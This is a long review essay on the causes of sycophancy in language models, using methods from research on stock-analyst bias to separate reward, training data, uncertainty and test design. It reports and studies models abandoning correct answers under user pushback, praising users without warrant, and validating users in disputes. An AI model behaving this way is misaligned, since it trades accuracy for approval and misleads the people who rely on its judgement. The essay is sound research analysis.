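# Why language models agree with their users: separating reward, training data, uncertainty and test design with methods from stock-analyst research

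## What sycophancy is, and what stock analysts have to do with it

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is a language model's shift towards what its user believes or wants, which makes its answers less accurate or its judgement less sound. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chat assistants are language models with further training. People use them to answer questions, check work and get advice, and sycophancy makes them less reliable for all three.

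Researchers usually provoke sycophancy in one of two ways. In the first, the user asks a multiple-choice question whose answer is C and adds "I think the answer is B", and a model that picks C when nobody offers an opinion picks B instead. In the second, the model has already answered C, the user objects with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model gives up C. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *deference*, which is movement towards a view the user states, from *capitulation*, which is giving up an answer already stated because the user objects. Most studies measure either behaviour with a single figure, the flip rate, which is the share of answers a model changes after the user states a view or objects.

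Agreeing with a user is often right, so a definition of sycophancy needs more than agreement. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a response sycophantic when the user gives a cue (a belief, a preference or a flattering self-description), the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift sacrifices accuracy, independent reasoning or a correction that was due. To test the last condition, they ask whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. Being warm passes this test, as does changing an answer because the user brought new evidence. The test is easy to apply to a multiple-choice question but much harder to apply to a business plan.

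### One word for several behaviours

Researchers disagree about which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by two distinctions: whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, tone and omission. Of these papers, 44 covered open agreement with a wrong but checkable claim. Only one covered a model quietly lowering its standards to suit a user's supposed ability.

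They then asked 106 researchers, 47 of whom had written a paper in the review, to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Dropping a correct answer after pushback had the highest mean rating, 2.13. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings 0.39, and deferential language 0.21. Excitement about talking to the user fell just below zero. The ranking is very stable when averaged over all the raters, but the reliability of a single rater was only 0.184 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This means that less than a fifth of the variation in individual ratings came from the behaviours. Still, 94.3% of the same people agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems.

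Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that challenges models' factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a benchmark of open-ended personal advice. Both rankings can be correct because the benchmarks measure different things. Most of the evidence about what causes sycophancy comes from questions with checkable answers, because researchers can tell when agreeing with the user made a model less accurate.

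The experts were much closer to consensus on the cause, with 88.7% agreeing that learning from human preferences, one step in a longer process, is primarily responsible.

### How developers make an assistant

Developers begin with a *base model*, which they train only to continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then a law on internet gambling, and eventually the rights of plant breeders. The model gave the right answer first, but its training had not taught it to stop there.

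In the next stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect example requests with good replies and train the model to imitate the replies. The model learns to use the format of a conversation and to follow instructions.

*Preference optimization* changes the training signal from imitation to approval. People, or models standing in for them, compare two replies to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores any reply. In the common Bradley–Terry form, if reply A scores *d* points more than reply B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more probable. Direct methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) skip the separate reward model and learn from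 the compared pairs. Many developers now add another stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

*Post-training* covers everything after the base model, so evidence that it made a model more agreeable doesn't show that the model was rewarded for agreeing. Supervised fine-tuning, for example, uses no approval score, although its example replies may be full of agreeable habits. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that in three open model families, most of the sycophancy was in place before preference optimization began, which is hard to reconcile with the 88.7% figure. The paper qualifies this result because much fine-tuning data comes from leading commercial models that have been through preference optimization. A reward that one company applied may therefore affect another company's model through the text it learns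 to imitate.

### Analysts, and three reasons for their optimism

Financial economists have studied a similar problem for decades. A sell-side analyst works for a brokerage such as Merrill Lynch, follows a number of companies, and publishes opinions about their shares for investors. (Buy-side analysts work for firms that invest money, such as Fidelity.) The two main forms of opinion are *recommendations* to buy, hold or sell a share, and *earnings forecasts*, which are predictions of a company's profit per share in a particular quarter or year.

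Forecasts are much easier to grade than recommendations. Once the company announces its earnings, a researcher subtracts the forecast from the announced figure. If the differences are negative on average, analysts have been too optimistic. Francis, Chen and colleagues (2004) explain in *Security Analyst Independence* that recommendations are hard to grade this way because "buy" usually specifies neither a precise return nor a date by which to expect it. Recommendations do visibly lean toward "buy", however. Butters (2026), in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, counted 12,840 ratings on the large American companies in that index, of which 59.4% were buys, 35.7% holds and 4.9% sells.

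Twelve buy ratings for every sell rating looks suspicious, especially given the banks' history. In April 2003, ten of the largest investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that included biased ratings of their own banking clients. But the tilt toward buy ratings has at least three possible explanations, and only one requires analysts to publish views they don't hold.

*Strategic distortion* means stating a more favourable view than one holds in order to benefit from it. An analyst's optimism can bring banking business and trading commissions to their brokerage house. It can also help the analyst's career. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that optimistic analysts made better job moves than equally accurate colleagues.

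*Selection* occurs when analysts choose to cover companies they like and avoid the others. Unfavourable opinions are then never published, so the average is too favourable even when every published opinion is sincere. *Cognitive bias* is honest error, as when an analyst reacts too little to bad news and keeps expecting more than the company will deliver. Francis and colleagues found evidence for all three.

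Studies draw the lines between these categories differently. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, group selection with honest over-optimism, because an analyst who picks favourite companies believes what they publish. The dissertation *Is analyst optimism intentional?* classes selection as deliberate, because there it means that an analyst reaches a pessimistic forecast and withholds it. Both can happen, and in either case the researcher's data has the same gap.

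To separate the explanations, researchers compared analysts with different incentives, compared what the same analyst told different audiences, and corrected for opinions that nobody published. Some of these methods have close counterparts in work on language models, while others have so far only been proposed by analogy.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Strategic distortion corresponds to the view that training rewards models for agreeing. Honest error corresponds to two explanations that don't require such a reward. A model may be unsure of the answer and so rely on the user, or it may have learned from its training text to go along with whatever someone has just said.

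The comparison with analysts is weaker for selection, because analysts choose which companies to cover, whereas a model answers almost every question it is given. Instead, developers decide which text goes into training, and researchers decide which questions and replies count in a test. Models do sometimes decline to answer, which loosely resembles an analyst staying silent. One base model that Yao and colleagues tested wrote no answer letter on up to a tenth of the items in some datasets.

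Researchers who study stock analysts have also worried that a test can create the effect it finds, because whether analysts looked optimistic depended on which statistic the researcher chose. Francis and colleagues describe work by Abarbanell and Lehavy on forecasts from 1985 to 1998. The mean error pointed to optimism because a small number of very large misses pulled it in that direction. But the median error was zero, and more forecasts were too low (48%) than too high (40%).

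A more fundamental difference between analysts and models concerns the word "strategic". An analyst has an employer, a salary and a private opinion. Since 2003, American rules have required analysts to certify that their reports reflect their own beliefs, which presumes that a report can differ from what its analyst believes. A model has no career, but its behaviour can be called strategic in two senses. The first is that reward shaped the behaviour, because agreeing replies scored well in training and so became more common. The second is that the model states something at odds with what it otherwise represents as true. Both senses apply to an analyst who slants a report for money, but in a model either can apply without the other.

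Reward could also produce agreement without such a gap. Training might change how the user's claim affects the model's internal processing, so that its internal state shifts along with its answer. There is some evidence that internal states can shift this way. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Joswin and colleagues in which the correct answer became harder to read from a model's hidden layers as the source of a wrong claim became more authoritative.

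A gap between what a model represents and what it states can also exist without the reward. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity. In every model, the probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly, with and without a negation. Several of the base models nevertheless answered badly when asked, and post-training corrected their answers. Those base models had received no preference reward, so it can't have caused the mismatch. The experiment had no user pressing for an answer, and a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model believes it. Still, when a model represents one thing and states another, we can't infer from that alone that reward taught it to.

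Ye and colleagues leave intent out of their definition, arguing that most experiments can't observe it. That is sensible for a definition, but anyone making a claim about causes has to specify which of the two meanings they intend, because the evidence for one is training history and for the other the model's internal state.

### Thirty answers in a hundred

Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 factual questions with four options each. In each prompt, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B". The model sides with the user on 30 questions. Each of the four explanations can account for that number (the figures below are invented for illustration).

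Reward can amplify a slight preference for agreement. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of siding with the user on each question before preference optimization, and raters slightly favour replies that agree with them. The reward model then learns what Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call an "agreement is good" heuristic. The usual training objective balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At its optimum, the odds of an agreeing reply are multiplied by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is the extra score for agreeing and β is the strength of the penalty. Raising the chance from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so *d* must be 1.35 times β. If β is 0.1, a common setting, *d* is 0.135. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to raters preferring the agreeing reply between 53% and 54% of the time. A preference that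 small would be hard to notice in the raters' choices, but it would triple how often the model sides with the user.

Inherited habit is agreement that a model learns from the base model's training text, without raters. In that text, people who volunteer an answer may usually be right, or the next speaker may usually go along with them. Either pattern makes B a more likely continuation after the words "I think the answer is B". In this case, the model sides with the user on 30 questions before preference optimization and on 30 afterwards.

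Yao and colleagues account for uncertainty by measuring two quantities, both in log-odds. Firmness is how far the model's own answer leads the user's option before the user says anything, and the push is how much of that lead the user's sentence removes. The answer can flip to the user's option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. For example, if the push is 1 on each of 100 questions, a model might keep its answer on 70 questions where it leads by 3 (about 20 to 1) and flip on the other 30, where it leads by 0.5 (less than 2 to 1). A second model that gave the user's opinion the same weight but had firm leads on every question would have a flip rate of zero. An unsure person would probably also move towards an option that someone else favours, and moving is a good policy if users are right often enough.

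Finally, the user may have had no influence at all. If the researcher picked tempting wrong answers for the user to suggest, the model may give those answers 30 times in 100 without the user's prompting. A *matched control*, the same conversation with only the user's pressure removed or neutralized, would then produce the same 30 wrong answers. Exclusions can also distort the rate. If the researcher asked 150 questions and discarded 50 replies that took no side, the model sided with the user on 30 of the 150 questions, or 20%, but the reported rate is 30%.

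A real count of 30 could mix all of these causes, and some mixtures may not be cleanly separable. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference training that made models more sycophantic although no single example in the data showed sycophantic agreement, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. The effect required both the training objective and the data, so calling its cause "reward" or "data" is partly a matter of taste.

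The remedy for sycophancy depends on its cause. If reward is responsible, developers can change the reward, and Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement for this purpose. If the model learned sycophancy from its training text, a correction at the last stage of training comes late, and Yang and colleagues argue for starting with the choice of data for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Filtering is not a reliable remedy either, because in the experiment with neutral-looking data it reduced sycophancy only when it removed a large part of the dataset.

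If a model agrees only because it is unsure, penalizing agreement could do harm by teaching it to defend weak guesses against users who are right. Better knowledge would help more, as would replies that show how uncertain the model was. If the 30 came from the test, retraining the model would be wasted effort, and the researcher needs to run the matched control and report the replies that were left out.

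## The view that models are rewarded for agreeing

On this view, a language model agrees with its user for much the same reason that an analyst at an investment bank rates a client's shares a buy: favourable statements have been rewarded more than unfavourable ones. This explanation doesn't require the model to want anything. Researchers can check separately whether raters favour agreement, whether reward models learn that preference and whether training strengthens it, and they have already done most of this.

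### What raters choose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) made the first broad check for sycophancy. They first tested five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found it in all of them. A wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy by as much as 27%, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when the user objected.

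Developers had used human feedback to train all five, so the researchers examined the feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which people had marked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and whether the reply matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a reply, with the other features held fixed.

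The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Six points is modest, but a smaller preference tripled agreement in the invented example of 100 questions.

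One weakness of the regression is that hh-rlhf doesn't record whether the user was right, and a rater who picks the reply that agrees with a correct user has made no mistake. The more recent *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, which labels each user claim by its validity, its stakes and how open the question is. These labels are meant to let a grader tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needed correcting.

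Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions, so that the user was always wrong. They compared a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the error. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the false reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. A bare correction could be as short as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", so this result may partly reflect a preference for explanations rather than for agreement. The correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

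Human raters also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was deliberately difficult: raters had no internet access, and each false reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. The raters weren't the users who held the misconceptions, so when they chose the false reply, it had probably persuaded them rather than flattered them, and paying raters to be less susceptible to flattery wouldn't fix that.

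Personal advice often contains no fact to check. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which introduced the advice benchmark of that name, compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for advice in three public preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, which is arguably more harmful. If raters don't reward that habit directly, it must come from another source or generalize from the habits they do reward.

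### How optimization enlarges a preference

A bias in the reward doesn't guarantee a matching change in the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. When they used Claude 2's reward model, two forms of sycophancy became less common as N grew: accepting a wrong answer that the user suggested, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's actual reinforcement learning, however, repeating the mistake about the poem became more common, as did feedback slanted towards work the user liked.

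*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives a formula for when agreement should rise and when it should fall. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the form of preference optimization that uses a reward model. For a single prompt in which the user holds a false belief, training at its optimum multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each possible reply by e^(*k* × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *k* is the strength of optimization, written as 1/β in the earlier example.

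Let *A* be 1 when a reply agrees with the user and 0 when it corrects them, so that the average of *A* is the chance of agreement. When *k* is small, e^(*k* × reward) is close to 1 + *k* × reward, and the effect of training is approximately

change in agreement ≈ *k* × Cov(*A*, reward).

The covariance is positive if agreeing replies tend to score above the average for that prompt, and negative if they tend to score below it. Because *A* is either 0 or 1, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the reward gap, where *p* is the starting chance of agreement and the gap is the mean reward of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones.

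Suppose the model agrees 40% of the time, and agreeing replies average 1.0 points while correcting replies average 0.5. The mean reward over all replies is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The mean of *A* times the reward is 0.4, and the product of the two means is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.12. The shorter expression gives the same result, 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. Agreement therefore rises by about 0.12 per unit of optimization strength. At *k* = 0.1, it would go from 40% to about 41.2%.

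This is only the initial slope. If every agreeing reply scores exactly half a point more than every correcting one, the full formula gives 52% agreement when *k* is 1 and 99% when *k* is 10 (a β of 0.1).

Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), the effect of a reward gap depends on the model's uncertainty, and the same gap moves an undecided model much more than a confident one. If the starting chance of agreement is 2%, a half-point gap adds only 0.01 to it per unit of optimization strength. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively protects it from this kind of amplification, which is true when optimization is weak. At *k* = 10, however, the same gap would raise agreement from 2% to 75%, so confidence gives little protection when optimization is strong and the reward is consistently biased.

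Strong optimization can change the rate of agreement in the opposite direction from weak optimization, because it favours the highest-scoring replies over typical ones. For example, if correcting replies all score 0.1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and 1% score 3, corrections have the higher average, and weak optimization makes agreement slightly less common. But at *k* = 2, the rare high-scoring replies raise agreement from 40% to 73%. Best-of-N sampling also depends more on the highest-scoring replies as N increases.

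The reward gap comes only from raters' comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. It depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply, so it isn't enough for them to choose agreement in most comparisons. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 99% of the time in the tenth, the average is negative and the reward will favour correction. This assumes the reward model is flexible enough to match the raters' choices. If it isn't, the result is guaranteed only when the raters' bias is larger than the reward model's error.

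Raters might prefer replies that agree with the user because those replies seem kinder, or because the raters share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

They tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Sharma's mixed results are to be expected if different tests contain different proportions of the two kinds of prompt.

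So truthful answers earned a higher reward on most prompts, even though the user was pressing for a falsehood. The reward view can still be right if the reward model favours agreement only some of the time. In that case, preference optimization should improve some answers and make others worse, and a single average flip rate would hide this.

### What users like

Unlike hired raters, users judge their own conversations. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States on how people respond when a chatbot takes their side.

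In two of the experiments, 804 and 801 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. One experiment also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

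Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot 6% to 9% more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher. A warmer style had no significant effect on the quality ratings, so people seem to have liked the endorsement itself rather than just a friendly manner.

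After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. In the first experiment with imagined disputes, the figures were 62% and 28%. A user misled this way can't easily serve as a check on the model, because the same reply made them more confident.

However, the comparison was rather stark. An earlier version of the paper (2025) includes the instructions for the live chat, which told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The conflicts were real, so the user may well have been right, and in that case the second chatbot was unfair. No experiment included a neutral reply, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The results show that people prefer endorsement to condemnation,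 but not how much they prefer it to candid advice that considers both sides.

The ratings also differ from the data usually used to train a reward model, because each participant judged one kind of reply without seeing the alternative next to it. Such preferences affect a model only if they reach its training, which depends on which users leave feedback and how the developer uses it. Developers have a commercial reason to keep users coming back, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this leaves them little incentive to reduce sycophancy. The developer's incentive is the closest parallel to that of the brokerage that profits from its analysts' optimism, but it shapes the model only if the developer's choices about training reflect it.

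### Agreement bias in recent reward models

Claude 2's reward model is old, and developers may have fixed the problem since. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the leader of a standard ranking. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct answer highest when the user offered no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user. An unbiased reward model would still score the correct answer highest, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

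| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

DeBERTa had picked the correct answer to every one of these questions, but it did so only 60% of the time once the user endorsed that answer (right-hand column). Apparently almost any added sentence can change its choice, so its 63% in the other column can't all be due to a bias towards agreement. The AllenAI model is a much clearer case of that bias. It almost never abandoned a correct answer that the user supported, but it gave up more than half of its correct answers when the user suggested something else. The spread among the newer models suggests that a developer's choice of reward model could make a large difference.

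Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for replacing human judgements with written rules or oversight by other models, which would not inherit the raters' biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) provides some evidence against this. In its experiment, a Gemma model chose between replies using Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model that scores replies on a set of named qualities, each with its own weight. The weight on sycophancy was positive. The bias may have come from Gemma's own training, in which case human preferences could still be the indirect source, but the experiment can't establish that.

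Naming the qualities lets developers penalize the unwanted one. This penalty made three models change their assessment of a text less when the user claimed to like or dislike it, including for kinds of text left out of training. Even with strong penalties, the user's opinion still had some effect.

### Changing the reward

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that, when subtracted from an agreeing reply's score, keeps optimization from increasing agreement with false beliefs. For each prompt, it compares the average of e^(*k* × reward) among agreeing replies with that average among correcting replies. If the first average is larger, the penalty is the logarithm of their ratio, divided by *k*. Otherwise it is zero. When every agreeing reply scores half a point too much, the penalty is half a point. The resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have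 produced among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, as measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ).

The penalty only brings agreement back to its starting rate, which is 40% in the worked example. It also requires the developer to know which prompts contain a false belief and to have a reliable detector of agreement. Both are hard outside factual tests, because users can imply their views and a model can agree by leaving things out. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The derivation also assumes that each reply either agrees or doesn't, and that training reaches its mathematical optimum. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling, but they have not tested whether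 their minimal version preserves more of the benefits of training.

In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) instead split the reward into parts. They argue that a single score can't distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that ignores evidence, so simply penalizing a model for changing its answer might just make it stubborn. They wrote 800 groups of prompts, each with one question, two opposing sets of evidence and three levels of pressure from a user claiming authority. They used the model's reply to the same evidence without pressure as the reference, which in effect builds a matched control into training.

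One part of the reward favours replies that stay close to this reference, and two others favour following the evidence, even when it contradicts the user. A fourth penalizes hedging and echoing the user's opinion, and a fifth rewards correct answers in mathematics and physics. Removing the first part raised the model's drift under pressure from 0.03 to 0.15 on the researchers' scale but barely changed the other measures, so the parts seem to control different behaviours.

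After this training, five models accepted a user's wrong suggestion 15 to 17 percentage points less often on SycophancyEval, the test set that Sharma's team had released. The training data didn't contain this form of pressure. However, the rates were still high, falling from 69–80% to 53–64%. The models did not improve on two kinds of sycophancy in the ELEPHANT benchmark, accepting the user's framing and taking the user's side in moral disputes. Training against claims of authority apparently doesn't teach a model to question a premise.

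In this study, the reward mattered more than the examples. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the replies it had written without pressure. Llama 3.1 initially kept its position under mild pressure in 98% of factual cases. Fine-tuning alone lowered this to 90%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 99%.

Deleting the bias from a finished reward model is harder. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to a bias, and removed it. This worked for biases about length, hedging and the position of an answer. But they could not reduce the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong without also reducing it for agreeing with users who were right, or causing some other problem. Penalties can have side effects too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimization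 towards another. It cites work by Beigi and colleagues in which a model trained to exploit only a reward model's bias towards length, or only its bias towards agreement, got worse on both.

### How much of the agreement comes from reward?

The main objection to the reward view is that a reward favouring agreement explains how training could make a model sycophantic, but not how much of its sycophancy came from training. In the worked example, the model agreed 40% of the time before optimization and 52% of the time at an optimization strength of 1. Someone who tested only the finished model could attribute all 52 percentage points to the reward, which added only 12.

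Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the very start of reinforcement learning, and concluded that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. They added that a reward model which strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out. That is a fair criticism of the reward, but it doesn't show that the reward produced the sycophancy, because a reward that neither favoured nor penalised agreement would also have left it in place.

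Measurements of reward models also don't establish that rewards cause assistants to agree with users. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much the biases they found carry over to assistants, and they note that the starting model, the training algorithm and the sampling of replies may also matter. Successful remedies are weak evidence about the cause too, because penalizing agreement should make it rarer whether the model learned it from raters or from its training text.

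Some evidence for the reward view comes closer to a causal test. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 2's reward model an explicit request for truthful replies and used it to select from the same kind of samples as before. The selected replies were consistently less sycophantic, and this difference came from the scoring, not the underlying model. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its supervised fine-tuned counterpart. I would not use either result to estimate how much sycophancy in general is due to reward, since the first involved selecting replies rather than training a model, and the second compared two checkpoints of one model.

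To estimate how much reward contributes to this agreement, researchers need to compare the same model at successive stages of training, as Yao and colleagues do, or study a case in which a developer changed the reward, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update in 2025.

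## The view that agreement is inherited from training text

Many base models side with the user, even though no rater has scored their replies. According to the inheritance view, they do so because their training text is full of agreement, and a program that predicts text well will reproduce it. Later training may change this tendency but isn't needed to produce it.

### Why predicting text could produce agreement

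Text with a given slant tends to be followed by text with the same slant. Someone who complains on a conservative forum about a tax will get most of their replies from other conservatives, and a model trained to predict those replies has to learn this pattern.

Suppose that half of all forums lean towards view A and half towards view B, and that 80% of the comments on each forum share its lean (these figures are invented). A model that has read one comment in favour of A should put the chance that the forum leans towards A at 80%. The chance that the next comment also favours A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, up from 50% before the model read anything. A second comment for A raises it to 76%. The commenters agree because they chose the same forum, not because they want to please anyone. A test that opens with a long biography of the user may work like several such comments, because each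 detail gives the model more evidence about the kind of text it is reading.

People also write letters, sales pitches and customer-service replies to please the recipient, so a model might learn to flatter whenever its text has a recipient. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea in *No Matter Who You Are*. They looked for internal features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B that indicate a text is addressed to someone, then strengthened or weakened those features while the model wrote.

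The base models could identify who was being spoken to about as well as the finished assistants, but changing the features consistently affected sycophancy only in the assistants. On posts about personal disputes, strengthening one feature raised the Gemma assistant's score for emotional validation from 0.50 to 0.81, while the base model's score stayed at 0.04. In at least one exception, weakening a feature in Llama's base model reduced how often the model abandoned correct answers from 48% to 29%. Overall, though, base models seem to learn that text has a reader without learning to please that reader, so the argument from like-minded text is the stronger of the two.

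### The early dispute over base models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models a short biography of a user, followed by a question with two possible answers. The questions were about politics, philosophy and research on language processing, and had no agreed answer. They measured how often the model chose the answer matching the user's views, where 50% would be chance. According to Yao and colleagues' summary, large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. Perez's team suggested that the cause might be online conversations between people with similar views, for example on Reddit.

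In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM base models on the same three sets of questions. Agreement rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 62-billion-parameter model, and by another 10.0% from there to the 540-billion-parameter model. When the researchers removed the user's opinion, the models no longer favoured the matching answers, so the opinion caused the agreement. Instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, then raised the smallest model's agreement by 26.0%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the tuning data contained nothing to teach a model to distinguish a user's opinion from a user's instruction. If so, this increase was also an effect of training data, but of data used after pre-training.

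The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) tested OpenAI's base models on the same questions about language-processing research and found almost no tendency to agree with the user. The base model davinci matched the user about 54% of the time, and larger models agreed no more often than smaller ones. Some of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, by contrast, matched the user more than 90% of the time. nostalgebraist also thought Anthropic's result was odd for a pure predictor of text, because the prompt described the assistant only by the label "Assistant", so a well-calibrated model should have been unsure whether the assistant would agree.

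Small differences in method don't explain the conflict. When nostalgebraist ended the prompt with the words Anthropic had used, davinci's agreement rose only to 57%, and a newer base model's agreement fell slightly. Counting the answers instead of averaging their probabilities also changed little. Others suspected that Anthropic's "base" model had already had some training as a polite assistant, but Perez said it had not.

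The models' ability may be part of the explanation. Wei and colleagues note that a larger model may be better at working out which answer the user would choose. The training text may also have differed. If only 60% of the comments on each invented forum shared its lean, one comment for A would raise the chance of another to 52%, close to davinci's rate. A model trained on more debate and fewer one-sided forums would then show little tendency to agree with its users, and the inheritance view would fit both results. This flexibility is also a weakness, because the view can fit almost any rate of agreement unless someone measures the training text. The three companies did not release theirs.

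More recent open models behave more like Anthropic's and Google's. When Yang and colleagues put Perez's questions to three base models, each sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time.

### Base models in chat format

For questions with checkable answers, the format of the test can reverse the result. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer. Llama 3.1 8B switched from a correct answer to the hinted one on 11 questions as a base model and on about 5,950 as an assistant. Four of the five model families showed a similar gap, and the researchers concluded that the weakness came largely from alignment training.

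Three months later, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) explained in *Many Biases, One Circuit* why such comparisons mislead. Most base models rarely answer correctly in an assistant's chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which both kinds of model can read, most base models followed the hints often. Turning the base model into an assistant made following hints significantly less common in four of the six families and more common in one.

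The later paper also looked for the mechanism, mainly in attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one place in the text to another. In three assistants, resetting eight heads to their state without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. Copying the base model's version of such heads into an assistant barely changed its behaviour, so later training had apparently not built the habit into those heads.

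Very little training was enough to make the habit appear in chat. The researchers fine-tuned Llama's base model on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations without misleading hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Even 200 examples of computer code had nearly the same effect. This is strong evidence for inheritance on multiple-choice tests, since so few examples could hardly have taught the model to defer. However, the same heads played only a modest part in sycophancy in free-form answers.

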